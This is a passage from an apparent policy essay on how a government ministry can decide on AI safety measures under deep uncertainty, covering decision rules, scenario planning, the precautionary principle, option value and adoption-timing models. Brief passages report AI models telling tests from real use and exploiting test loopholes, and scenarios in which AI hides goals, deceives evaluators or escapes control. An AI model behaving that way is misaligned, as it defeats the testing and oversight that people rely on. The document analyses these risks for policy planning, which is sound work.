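| Forty engineers for ten years | 40 million | One-thousandth | +60 million | +560 million |
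| Emergency powers | 20 billion | One-tenth | −10 billion | +40 billion |
| Ban on the largest models | 500 billion | One-half | −450 billion | −200 billion |

The range is enough to justify the engineers and reject the ban, but not to decide on the emergency powers, which are worth having at 6% and not at 1%. The table shows that disagreement about the risk matters more for some decisions than for others. How to choose without an agreed probability in cases like the emergency powers is a separate problem.

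Ranges also have problems. Someone has to choose the ends, and a sceptic could reasonably ask why the lower end is 1% rather than 0.1%. If the lower end is zero, it will stay there, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

The philosopher Adam Elga gives another objection in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Someone who puts the chance of an event between 10% and 80% is offered two bets. The first loses 10 if the event happens and wins 15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse. Either bet could have a negative expected value, so the person may decline both, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Two departments could make the same mistake if one turns down a measure that helps when AI advances quickly and the other turns down one that helps when it stalls. They can avoid this by considering the measures together.

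### Side effects that nobody can weigh

So far the officials have assumed that their measures would reduce the risk. Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean not knowing whether an action will do more good than harm once all its effects are counted.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argues that much of this ignorance is harmless. Helping someone across a road will alter countless later events, perhaps including who is born, but we can ignore those changes because we have no reason to expect them to be bad rather than good. Ignorance becomes a problem when we have specific reasons on both sides and cannot weigh them. For example, the ministry's engineers might find a dangerous fault, but they might also give companies official approval that speeds up the release of new models, or quit the ministry and build more powerful models themselves.

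Andreas Mogensen combines this problem with imprecise probabilities in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). He considers a rule that permits any option unless another does better at every probability in the range. Under that rule, we may be unable to say that giving to a charity that prevents malaria is better than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children, because saving lives has indirect effects over many centuries that are too large and too uncertain.

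A ministry that is mainly responsible for people alive in the next few decades can avoid the worst of this, since it doesn't have to add up effects over many centuries. But nearer side effects still matter, whether the risk is 1% or 6%. If the engineers reduced the chance of catastrophe by one-thousandth and a faster race between companies raised it by two-thousandths, the programme would do harm at any level of risk. Officials can look for evidence of such side effects, for example by checking whether companies release models sooner after passing a government test.

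Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) considers a related doubt, that some later event may cancel the good an action does today. If the chance of such an event is 1% a year, 78% of the expected effect remains after 25 years, but only about 0.004% after 1,000. Tarsney finds that the far future can still dominate a decision because so many people might live in it, although on some plausible assumptions this result depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. His challenge is serious for someone who funds AI safety for the sake of people living in a million years, but it is a weak objection to preventing a catastrophe before 2050.

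### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that some people in AI safety reason like Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness made belief in God worthwhile. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh every other concern.

Hayden Wilkinson accepts something close to this in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Suppose we can certainly save 1,000 lives. A slightly smaller chance of saving a million seems better, and an even smaller chance of saving a billion seems better still. After enough such steps, we reach a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number. If each option is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say at which step the exchange stopped being worthwhile, or give up the assumption that if A is better than B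 and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton defends treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, and sets his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a much higher threshold of one in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk that such men ignore.

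Dividing a risk into shorter periods can bring each part under a threshold. AIRO puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 12 months at 0.01%, which is Buffon's threshold. A minister who looked only one year ahead could dismiss the risk, even though the estimate from the same models is 6% by 2050. Anyone who uses a threshold should apply it to the whole period that the decision affects.

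Nobody in this dispute would treat a 1% risk as negligible, so the ministry can prepare for a catastrophe without settling the dispute. The disagreement becomes more relevant when officials consider their own contribution. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% and the engineers would reduce it by a thousandth of its value, the chance that they make the difference is one in 100,000, which Buffon would ignore but Monton would not.

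The officials can still value the programme without counting any future generations. In a country of 60 million people, a catastrophe that killed a tenth of the population would kill six million. A one-in-100,000 chance of preventing that saves 60 lives on average. Since the programme costs 40 million, that is about 670,000 per life, which is good value by the standards of most public safety spending. But if the engineers reduced the risk by only one part in 10,000, the programme would save six lives on average, at nearly 7 million each, and the minister could probably save more people by spending the money on hospitals.

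## Comparing policies across several futures

The emergency powers were worth having if the chance of catastrophe was 6% but not if it was 1%, and the officials have no good way to choose between those figures. They can still compare policies by writing down how each would turn out in several futures. Sometimes one policy does well enough in all of them that the officials can choose it without knowing the exact probabilities.

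### One table and three rules

Suppose transformative AI could arrive soon (by 2032), later (by 2060) or not at all. The ministry can wait, build capacity by hiring testers and preparing laws, or impose strict controls on AI companies now. The table gives an invented loss for each combination, counting both the damage AI does and the cost of the policy.

| Policy | Soon | Later | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
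| Waiting | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Building capacity | 40 | 8 | 6 |
| Strict controls now | 25 | 30 | 35 |

No policy is best in every future. Waiting does no harm if transformative AI never comes, but it is disastrous if it comes soon. Strict controls limit the damage in that case, but in the other two futures businesses spend years paying for protection they do not need.

The **worst-case rule**, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, selects the policy whose largest loss is smallest. The largest losses are 100 for waiting, 40 for capacity and 35 for strict controls, so the rule selects strict controls. It requires no probabilities, but it leaves out most of the table. Compared with capacity, strict controls reduce the largest possible loss by only 5, while they increase the loss by 22 if AI arrives later and by 29 if it never does.

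The economist John Harsanyi objected to the rule in 1975 with the example of someone who has a dull job offer in New York, where she lives, and a much better one in Chicago. Under the rule, she should take the dull job, because the plane to Chicago might crash.

The **regret rule**, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, measures how much worse each policy does than the best one for the same future. If AI arrives soon, the best policy loses 25, so waiting, which loses 100, has a regret of 75. The rule picks the policy whose greatest regret across the futures is smallest.

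| Policy | Soon | Later | Not at all | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 75 | 2 | 0 | 75 |
| Building capacity | 15 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Strict controls now | 0 | 22 | 35 | 35 |

This time the choice is capacity. The regret rule uses more of the table, but adding an option can change its result even when that option is not chosen. Suppose an official adds a complete halt to AI development, with losses of 0, 60 and 70. The lowest possible loss if AI arrives soon is now 0, so capacity's greatest regret rises to 40, while that of strict controls stays at 35. The halt's greatest regret is 70, so the rule now selects strict controls.

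**Expected loss** multiplies each loss by the probability of its future and adds the results. If p is the chance that transformative AI arrives soon, and the other two futures are equally likely, the expected losses are:

- waiting: 5 + 95p
- building capacity: 7 + 33p
- strict controls: 32.5 − 7.5p

At a p of 20%, these are 24, 13.6 and 31. If the other two futures are equally likely, capacity has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between about 3% and 63%. It still does for any split between those two futures if p is between about 9% and 59%. Advisers who put p at 15% and 50% can therefore recommend the same policy.

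### The precautionary principle

Supporters of strict controls often appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, this means that uncertainty alone does not justify inaction. But the ministry cannot use the principle to choose between building capacity and imposing controls, because both are precautions and officials still have to work out which is cost-effective.

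Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require an activity to stop until somebody shows that it is safe, which comes close to the worst-case rule. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle forbids everything, including the precaution itself, because regulation also has dangers. In the table, for example, strict controls lose 35 if transformative AI never arrives.

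The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would use the worst-case rule only when nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could end in an outcome they cannot accept. The ministry's table does not meet the last condition, because a loss of 40 is hardly less acceptable than one of 35. If capacity risked human extinction and controls did not, Gardiner's principle would favour controls much more strongly.

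### If preparation comes too late

The case for capacity depends on it working in time. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, when the ministry has hired only half its engineers and Parliament is still debating the law, the loss under capacity might be 90 instead of 40. Its expected loss then becomes 7 + 83p, and it is the best choice only if p is between about 17% and 28%.

The next table shows how the range shrinks as capacity's loss in the "soon" future grows.

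| Capacity's loss if AI arrives soon | Capacity is the best choice if p is between |
|---|---|
| 40 | 3% and 63% |
| 60 | 5% and 42% |
| 75 | 7% and 34% |
| 90 | 17% and 28% |
| 95 | Never |

The officials earlier put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at between a third and just over a half. If they use that range as a rough guide to p, capacity is the better choice throughout it when capacity's loss is 40, but strict controls are better throughout when that loss is 90. The choice under the regret rule also changes to strict controls, because capacity's greatest regret rises from 15 to 65.

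The ministry may be able to choose without an exact probability, but its choice depends on the estimated losses, which are also guesses. Some of them are easier to improve than guesses about when AGI will arrive. The ministry can find out how long it takes to recruit a tester, whether companies would give testers access to unreleased models, and how quickly a minister could use a new power. The answers could move the estimated loss from the capacity policy towards 40 or 90, and so settle the choice even if the advisers still disagree about the date.

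### Robust decision making, step by step

A table with three futures is small enough to work through by hand. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe a method for larger problems, robust decision making, which they developed at RAND. It starts with a plan and looks for futures in which the plan would fail. They argue that the usual approach of predicting the future and then finding the best policy for it leads either to gridlock, as people fight over the prediction, or to overconfidence in a plan that fails when the prediction is wrong.

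1. Decision-makers and the people affected agree on their goals, list the policies they are considering and list what they do not know.
2. Analysts use a computer model to work out how a policy performs in hundreds or thousands of cases, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the cases where the policy fails from those where it succeeds.
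4. The decision-makers compare the policies' strengths and weaknesses. They then choose one, or change a policy to fix its weakness and go back to the first step.

The table of ranges above is a small example of the third step. It varies two assumptions, the chance that AI arrives soon and the damage if preparation is late, and shows that capacity fails when both are high. Someone who wants strict controls instead would have to believe that both are high.

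Lempert and colleagues tested the method on a water plan. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, planned to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. The plan did not consider climate change. Two years later, RAND tested it in 200 cases that combined different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water, the agency's success in carrying out the plan and people's use of water-saving technology. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

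The plan failed in about 120 cases. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the underground reserves fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imports by more than expected. The analysts then tried other plans.

| Plan | Cases that failed, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The 2005 plan on a fixed schedule | About 120 |
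| The same plan, reviewed every five years and corrected if supply falls too far behind demand | About 30 |
| The reviewed plan, with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years | 25 |

The agency chose the last of these. Making all the improvements the analysts considered would have prevented almost every failure, even without reviews, but would have been the hardest option to carry out. According to Lempert and colleagues, the exercise also won over customers who doubted climate change, presumably because they could agree that the plan had a weak point without accepting a climate forecast.

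The result is impressive, but it was reported by the method's own developers, and the failures they counted occurred in a model. Only one course of weather will actually happen, so nobody can check how many of the other cases the new plan would have survived. Reviews every five years also suit water planning better than AI policy. A reservoir usually empties slowly enough for planners to notice, but AI can change a lot between reviews. ChatGPT, for example, did not exist five years ago.

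### Choosing the futures

Robust decision making lets people avoid stating probabilities, but critics can object that choosing the set of futures implicitly assigns them. Suppose the ministry considers a loss acceptable if it is 30 or less. Each of the three policies in the original table is then acceptable in two futures out of three. Suppose an analyst then divides "not at all" into a future where chips run short and one where current methods reach their limit, with the same losses in both. Capacity becomes acceptable in three futures out of four and strict controls in two. If she instead divides "soon" by whether an American or a Chinese company gets there first, strict controls are acceptable in three and capacity in two. Which policy appears more robust therefore depends on how she divides the futures, even though nothing in the world has changed.

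Duplicates like these don't change the results of the worst-case and regret rules, but leaving out a future can. If the analyst drops the "soon" future because it sounds like science fiction, the regret rule favors waiting. Leaving a future out has the same effect on the decision as giving it a probability of zero, which is neglect even if nobody intended it.

A related objection comes from statistical theory. Under fairly general conditions, any policy worth considering has the lowest expected loss for some set of probabilities. Someone who picks strict controls by the worst-case rule is therefore acting as if the chance of "soon" were at least 63%, assuming the other two futures are equally likely. On this view, she might as well state her probabilities so that others can dispute them.

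These objections are right about counting cases. The water plan's 120 failures out of 200 do not mean that it had a 60% chance of failing. The objections apply less to the search for weak points, because splitting a future in two does not change the conditions under which a policy fails. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that a small set of scenarios can look arbitrary or biased, which is one of their reasons for using so many.

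A single best estimate can depend on a hidden, arbitrary choice. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a law under which the government shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both agencies had assumed that, without the law, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack.

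Lempert and colleagues varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would pay the uninsured. The law saved taxpayers money at almost any level of payment above zero. Congress renewed it, although we can't tell how much the analysis influenced that decision.

### Info-gap analysis

In info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, analysts start with a best guess and work out how wrong it could be before a policy's result became unacceptable. The policy that tolerates the largest error is the most robust. Engineers use the method for problems such as designing a building without knowing exactly what loads an earthquake will put on it.

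Suppose the ministry will accept an expected loss of up to 30. With the original losses, and if the other two futures are equally likely, waiting is acceptable if p is at most 26%, capacity if p is at most 70%, and strict controls if p is at least 33%. The table shows how far p can move from each of two guesses before each policy's expected loss exceeds 30.

| Policy | Starting from a guess of 15% | Starting from a guess of 60% |
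|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 11 points | Already fails |
| Building capacity | 55 points | 10 points |
| Strict controls now | Already fails | 27 points |

With a guess of 15%, the analysis ranks waiting above strict controls, even though strict controls are acceptable for about two-thirds of all possible values of p and waiting is acceptable for only about a quarter. This is the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich's main objection to info-gap analysis. The method searches outward from the first guess, which is likely to be badly wrong under severe uncertainty, and if the guess is badly wrong, so is the ranking. He also argues that the method is a version of the worst-case rule, but Ben-Haim disputes this.

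Its defenders reply that no one has anything better than a best guess, and that it helps to know how wrong the guess can be before a policy fails. That seems reasonable when the experts roughly agree. But if one adviser says 15% and another says 60%, the officials should run the calculation from both figures and see whether the answer changes. Here it does, since capacity ranks first when they start from 15% and strict controls rank first when they start from 60%.

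### Two sets of scenarios for 2030

Officials can test their policies against scenarios that have already been published. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers the British government five. Earlier that year, the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) described four, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Neither report gives probabilities for its scenarios.

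| | UK government | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest future | AI improves more slowly but is still well ahead of 2026 | Progress largely stops at about the level of late 2025 |
| Fastest future | AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work and has hidden goals | AI equals or surpasses people in most or all abilities |
| What else varies | Access to models, security, adoption, jobs and international cooperation | Which abilities improve, such as memory, social skills or robotics |

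The OECD's set covers a slower future than the British one. A ministry that used only the British scenarios would not consider how its plans would fare if AI stopped improving. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also offers five scenarios, including a new "AI winter", a long period of little progress. The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues uses evidence only up to October 2025, and AI has improved a good deal since, so a stall beginning now would leave more capable systems in use than the paper describes.

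Their middle path may also underestimate the pace of progress. If progress continues, they expect AI in 2030 to do many professional tasks that take a person a month. Extending METR's trend put AI doing month-long software tasks in spring 2027. METR's test tasks are tidier than professional work, but an official should not assume that "progress continues" means progress at the present rate.

Most of the experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected AI in 2030 to fall between slowing and continuing progress. All of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible and had little confidence in their own predictions.

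The British scenarios are more useful for testing policies, because they vary things other than the speed of progress. AI is equally capable in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, but security measures contain most of the harm in Slow Burn, while in Open Frontier criminals widely use openly published models that are nearly as capable as private ones. The next table shows how two of the ministry's proposals might fare.

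| British scenario | Forty engineers | Power to withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Find ordinary security faults | Rarely needed |
| Open Frontier | Useful, but have far more models to test | Mostly useless once people have copies |
| Augmented Growth | Help check that companies follow shared standards | Useful as a last resort |
| Transformation Economy | No help with mass job losses | Could cut firms off from systems they depend on |
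| Take-Off | AI systems may deceive them | Useful only before AI controls critical services |

The power does badly in Open Frontier even though progress is slow there, so the officials would not have found the problem even with a perfect forecast of when AGI will arrive. They could add a different measure for that future, such as helping hospitals and power companies fix their software faster.

The Government Office for Science also explains how it chose its scenarios, which bears on the objection that such choices bring in unstated probabilities. For the first set, in 2023, its staff took five uncertainties with two extremes each, making 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update broadly kept the same uncertainties, split one of them in two and added a more hopeful scenario. The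 selection was careful, but any of the 27 other combinations could contain the future that matters. The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing in response to AI, so they are suitable for testing policies, but the harms they describe are not forecasts.

### Planning for the wrong pandemic

The UK's preparations for Covid-19 show what can happen when a government relies on one scenario. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concludes that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's 2019 risk assessment included an influenza pandemic that would kill 820,000 people and a new infectious disease, modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, that would kill 200. It had no scenario for a new disease that spread as widely as influenza.

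The planners had prepared for the wrong kind of disease, though they had not underestimated how many people a pandemic could kill. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, far fewer than in the influenza scenario. They assumed that influenza would spread whatever anyone did, so they prepared to cope with the deaths rather than prevent them. They also assumed that basic contact tracing would contain a new disease like SARS, so they did not build what the UK needed for Covid-19, a system for testing people and tracing their contacts that could grow to cover the whole country.

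Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that no government can plan for everything. Her staff did not have the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios, and the system relied on adapting general abilities to whatever happened. Hallett agrees that nobody can foresee everything, but she does not accept this as an excuse for the gap in planning. The coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS had already led to outbreaks, so a larger coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable.

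Her judgment benefits from hindsight, and planners in 2019 could have named several other diseases that never came. Still, one more scenario would have been enough to expose the assumption that every large pandemic would behave like influenza.

Hallett also thinks governments should give less weight to likelihood when they choose what to plan for, since likelihood is hard to estimate and unlikely events still happen. This is good advice for choosing scenarios, but less useful for dividing a budget. The officials should ask how each policy would work in an unlikely future, and then consider how probable that future is when deciding how much to spend.

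The case also casts doubt on the common advice, repeated by Sarma and colleagues, that tools prepared for harsher scenarios often serve well in milder ones. The influenza scenario had more deaths than Covid-19, but the plan for it was nearly useless against Covid-19. A ministry that prepares only for a superintelligent AI seizing power may have nothing ready when criminals use an ordinary AI model to shut down hospitals.

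### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

There is little evidence that using scenarios improves decisions. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its first AI scenarios widely and regularly ask for them. That shows demand, but officials may find an exercise interesting and then do what they had already planned. To measure the effect, somebody would have to wait and compare how decisions turned out in similar departments that did and did not use scenarios.

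Laboratory research offers a little support for scenario planning. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment in which the method made management students less likely to change their choice when the same facts were worded differently. The effect may not carry over to ministers, who have budgets to defend.

Scenarios can also make judgment worse. Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* that when experts imagined many possible futures in detail, the probabilities they gave could add up to well over 100%. Scenarios are therefore safer for finding a plan's weak points than for estimating probabilities.

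An exercise can identify the right problem and still change nothing. In 2016, British officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice, which led to recommendations for work on quarantine and traveller screening. Hallett lists the failure to learn from past exercises among the main faults in the country's preparations. The ministry could guard against this by writing down its preferred policy before and after each exercise, along with who will act on any difference and by when. If several exercises change nothing, officials should either take them more seriously or stop holding them.

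### Policies that depend on timelines

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues offers a way to sort AI policies before testing them. Some are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through an entirely different technology. They include technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. Others depend on the timeline. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if powerful AI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is further off. Officials who choose such a policy should say which assumption it depends on and when they will check it.

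Sarma and colleagues also match different kinds of policy to different kinds of evidence.

| Kind of policy | When to act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When an AI system shows a dangerous ability, even before its release | The ability can do harm as soon as it exists |
| Research, training and infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | Projects take years, and stopping and restarting them is expensive |
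| Help for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change, using systems built beforehand | The effects are measurable, but new systems take years to set up |

For security, they recommend planning for the shorter plausible timelines. Under this approach, the forty engineers are worth hiring on any timeline, while the case for the emergency powers depends on AI becoming dangerous fairly soon.

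The scheme is a sensible first sort, but some policies depend on timelines more than they appear to. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that, on the shortest timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. Building capacity, which seemed to work on any timeline, would then lose 90 rather than 40. They therefore recommend starting immediately and prioritizing whatever can be done quickly. For example, a ministry could borrow ten experienced testers from universities this month and spend the next two years recruiting the other thirty.

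The advice to support innovation regardless of forecasts is more doubtful. Sarma and colleagues write partly for American officials who want to keep their country's lead in AI. If faster research brings dangerous systems closer, the right amount of support depends on how soon those systems might arrive and how well prepared the country is. Research on defending computer networks would be a safer choice than research on making AI models more powerful.

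### The case for resilience, and where it fails

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar list of policies from different assumptions. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because a new method has to become a useful product and firms then have to reorganise their work around it, which takes much longer than improving a test score. They doubt that a superintelligent machine will suddenly escape human control, and they think AI's slow spread gives people time to notice harms and respond.

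Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means acting now so that society can cope better with whatever happens later. Some of their measures protect institutions that AI might weaken, such as a free press. Others help governments understand AI, such as hiring technical experts and requiring companies to disclose more. They also recommend better reporting of accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and more use of AI by people who defend computer networks. Most of these measures would help even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the speed of AI, so people who disagree about superintelligence can support them.

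They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted companies. They argue that such a policy is hard to enforce and would leave society relying on a handful of organisations whose failure would affect everyone. The Open Frontier scenario supports the point about enforcement, since a ban on sharing models does little once the models have spread.

The Covid-19 pandemic also strengthens the case for resilience. Hallett found that British health and social care were running close to or beyond capacity before the pandemic, and that much of the population was already in poor health. Spare hospital beds and a healthier population would have helped whether the threat was influenza, a coronavirus or a disease nobody had imagined.

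But resilience needs time to work. Suppose a harm builds up evenly over T months, and society needs six months to notice and stop it. The response then prevents a share of the harm equal to 1 − 6/T. It prevents 90% of a harm that builds up over five years, half of one that takes a year, and none of one that takes six months or less. Sarma and colleagues raise the same concern about jobs. Retraining depends on workers losing their jobs over several years and on new kinds of work appearing, so it could fail if AI replaced many kinds of office work at once.

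Irreversible harm is a harder problem because even a fast response cannot undo it. A country that can rebuild its power grid after a cyberattack still cannot recall published model weights that help people design a pandemic virus. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some measures they favour for AI as a normal technology, such as openly released models and more competition, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone who expects a superintelligent AI soon has good reason to reject those measures but can still support the rest of their list.

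The ministry can plan for both views by sorting harms by how fast they develop and whether people can recover from them. It can rely mainly on resilience to deal with fraud, ordinary cyberattacks and gradual job losses. An AI-designed pathogen or a system that escapes control requires safeguards that work before the harm begins, such as screening synthetic DNA orders and testing models before release.

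## Acting now or waiting for more evidence

The harms that need safeguards in advance are also the ones governments know least about. If an official proposes compulsory tests before companies release AI models, critics will ask what harm the tests would prevent. She cannot point to an example of the worst harms because they have not happened, and if she waits for one, the tests will come too late to prevent it.

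### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can still change the course of a new technology, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

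One of Collingridge's examples was the motor car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Governments could still have planned towns that needed fewer cars, but they saw no reason to. Sixty years later they knew about smog and congestion, but by then whole suburbs depended on driving.

A technology becomes harder to control partly because people and institutions adjust to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups form around a technology they have an interest in keeping and obstruct later controls. With AI, this is happening while the risks are still poorly understood. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

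Genus and Stirling complain that researchers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but pay less attention to his remedies. Collingridge wanted decisions about technology to be corrigible, meaning that people can discover a mistake and correct it cheaply. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones that depend on expensive, specialised infrastructure. A ministry could apply this by using models from more than one company across its benefit offices.

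### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge described a technology that matures once, but with AI, governments repeatedly return to the early stage because new models can have abilities that nobody has studied.

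Some of the evidence is also getting harder to collect. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep information private. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report's finding that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems.

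The dilemma is less serious for some harms than for others. Researchers have robust evidence about AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, while they rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory for risks from future abilities. The ministry can therefore ask for good data before it writes rules on fraud, but it cannot apply the same standard to loss of control.

In 2025, several AI developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but considers waiting for conclusive evidence unacceptable when the harm would be severe. It still postpones work on some risks until more is known about the relevant abilities, because it assumes researchers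 will foresee those risks in time to address them.

### Option value

Waiting can be valuable when it keeps a choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that a planner who compares only average costs and benefits will choose irreversible projects too often. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year.

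Suppose a dam would be worth 10, and the valley it would flood has a 25% chance of containing a rare species. The valley is worth 30 if the species lives there and nothing otherwise, so its average value is 7.5, and building the dam looks better without more information. Now suppose a one-year survey would show whether the species lives there, and the delay would reduce the dam's value by 1. The government would then build the dam in 75% of cases, gaining 9, and keep the valley in the other 25%, gaining 30. The average is 14.25, which is 4.25 more than the value of building immediately. This difference is the option value. It would disappear if the government could cheaply restore the valley later, or if the survey could not reveal anything.

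Publishing a model's weights, like flooding a valley, can't be undone, whereas a company that waits can still publish them next year. This option value is a reason for caution about release, even if publishing looks slightly better on average.

The same reasoning can count against regulation. Robert Pindyck explains in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000) that lasting pollution is a reason to act early, but money spent on pollution controls is a reason to wait, because it can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be small. An AI law can also be hard to repeal, because large companies that have paid to comply may defend it to keep out competitors.

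So the ministry has to compare what it would lose permanently by acting with what it would lose permanently by waiting, rather than simply say that it is keeping its options open. It can give the forty engineers other work if AI progress stalls. Emergency powers are harder to undo, but an expiry date would help, since Parliament would have to vote to keep them.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) calculate how quickly an economy should adopt a promising but possibly dangerous technology. They assume that every industry can use the technology and that it improves faster than the one it replaces. It may also turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot go back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology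 has become.

In the numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. When it arrives, each industry using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to stop using it. The damage ranges from one to five times the industry's output. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, so the estimated chance falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

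The best policy in this example is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, beginning with the industries where it could do the least damage. Adoption reaches every industry after about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

It may seem odd that a better technology should spread more slowly. The reason is that damage grows with the technology's capability. Consider an industry that produces 1 a year with the technology and suffers damage of 5, a net loss of 4. If the loss grows at a rate of g a year and the future is discounted at 4%, the total loss is

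4 / (0.04 − g)

This comes to about 286 if g is 2.6% and 2,000 if g is 3.8%. Fast growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little. When the damage is smaller than the industry's output, the result reverses, and faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this if the government set a different rate for each industry. A single rate could slow adoption in every industry, but it could not make a dangerous industry wait longer than a safe one if companies in the dangerous industry would lose less themselves. A government could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date and allow it in the others.

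The forty- and sixty-year figures are illustrations that depend heavily on the model's assumptions. A growth rate of 3.8% is very close to the 4% discount rate, and the model cannot handle growth at or above the discount rate, which transformative AI might bring. The model also assumes a single planner, with no rival country that might adopt the technology first.

The model also makes an even more doubtful assumption, that people learn about the danger just by waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn more from early use, which would favour trials in a few industries. Years without harm are also weaker evidence if the technology keeps changing. For example, ten safe years of chatbots would be little evidence that an AI system could run a power grid safely.

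### When waiting is worth it

A smaller example shows what the ministry's choice depends on. Suppose a harm of 100 has a 20% chance of being real. Acting now costs 15 and prevents the harm. If the ministry waits, it will act only if a warning comes. Acting then also costs 15, but prevents the harm only 80% of the time.

If the harm is real and a warning comes, the ministry pays 15 and still has a 20% chance of losing 100, for an average cost of 35. If no warning comes, it loses 100. With w as the chance that a real harm produces a warning, the expected cost of waiting is

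0.2 × [35w + 100(1 − w)] = 20 − 13w

If a warning is certain, waiting costs 7 on average, compared with 15 for acting now. Waiting saves money because there is an 80% chance that the ministry never has to act. But if the chance of a warning is below about 38%, waiting costs more than 15 on average, so acting now is better.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost of waiting if a warning is certain | Acting now is better if the chance of a warning is below |
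|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 38% |
| Acting late costs 30 | 10 | 50% |
| Acting late works 60% of the time | 11 | 56% |
| 20% of harmless futures produce a false warning | 9.4 | 57% |
| Acting late works 40% of the time | 15 | 100% |

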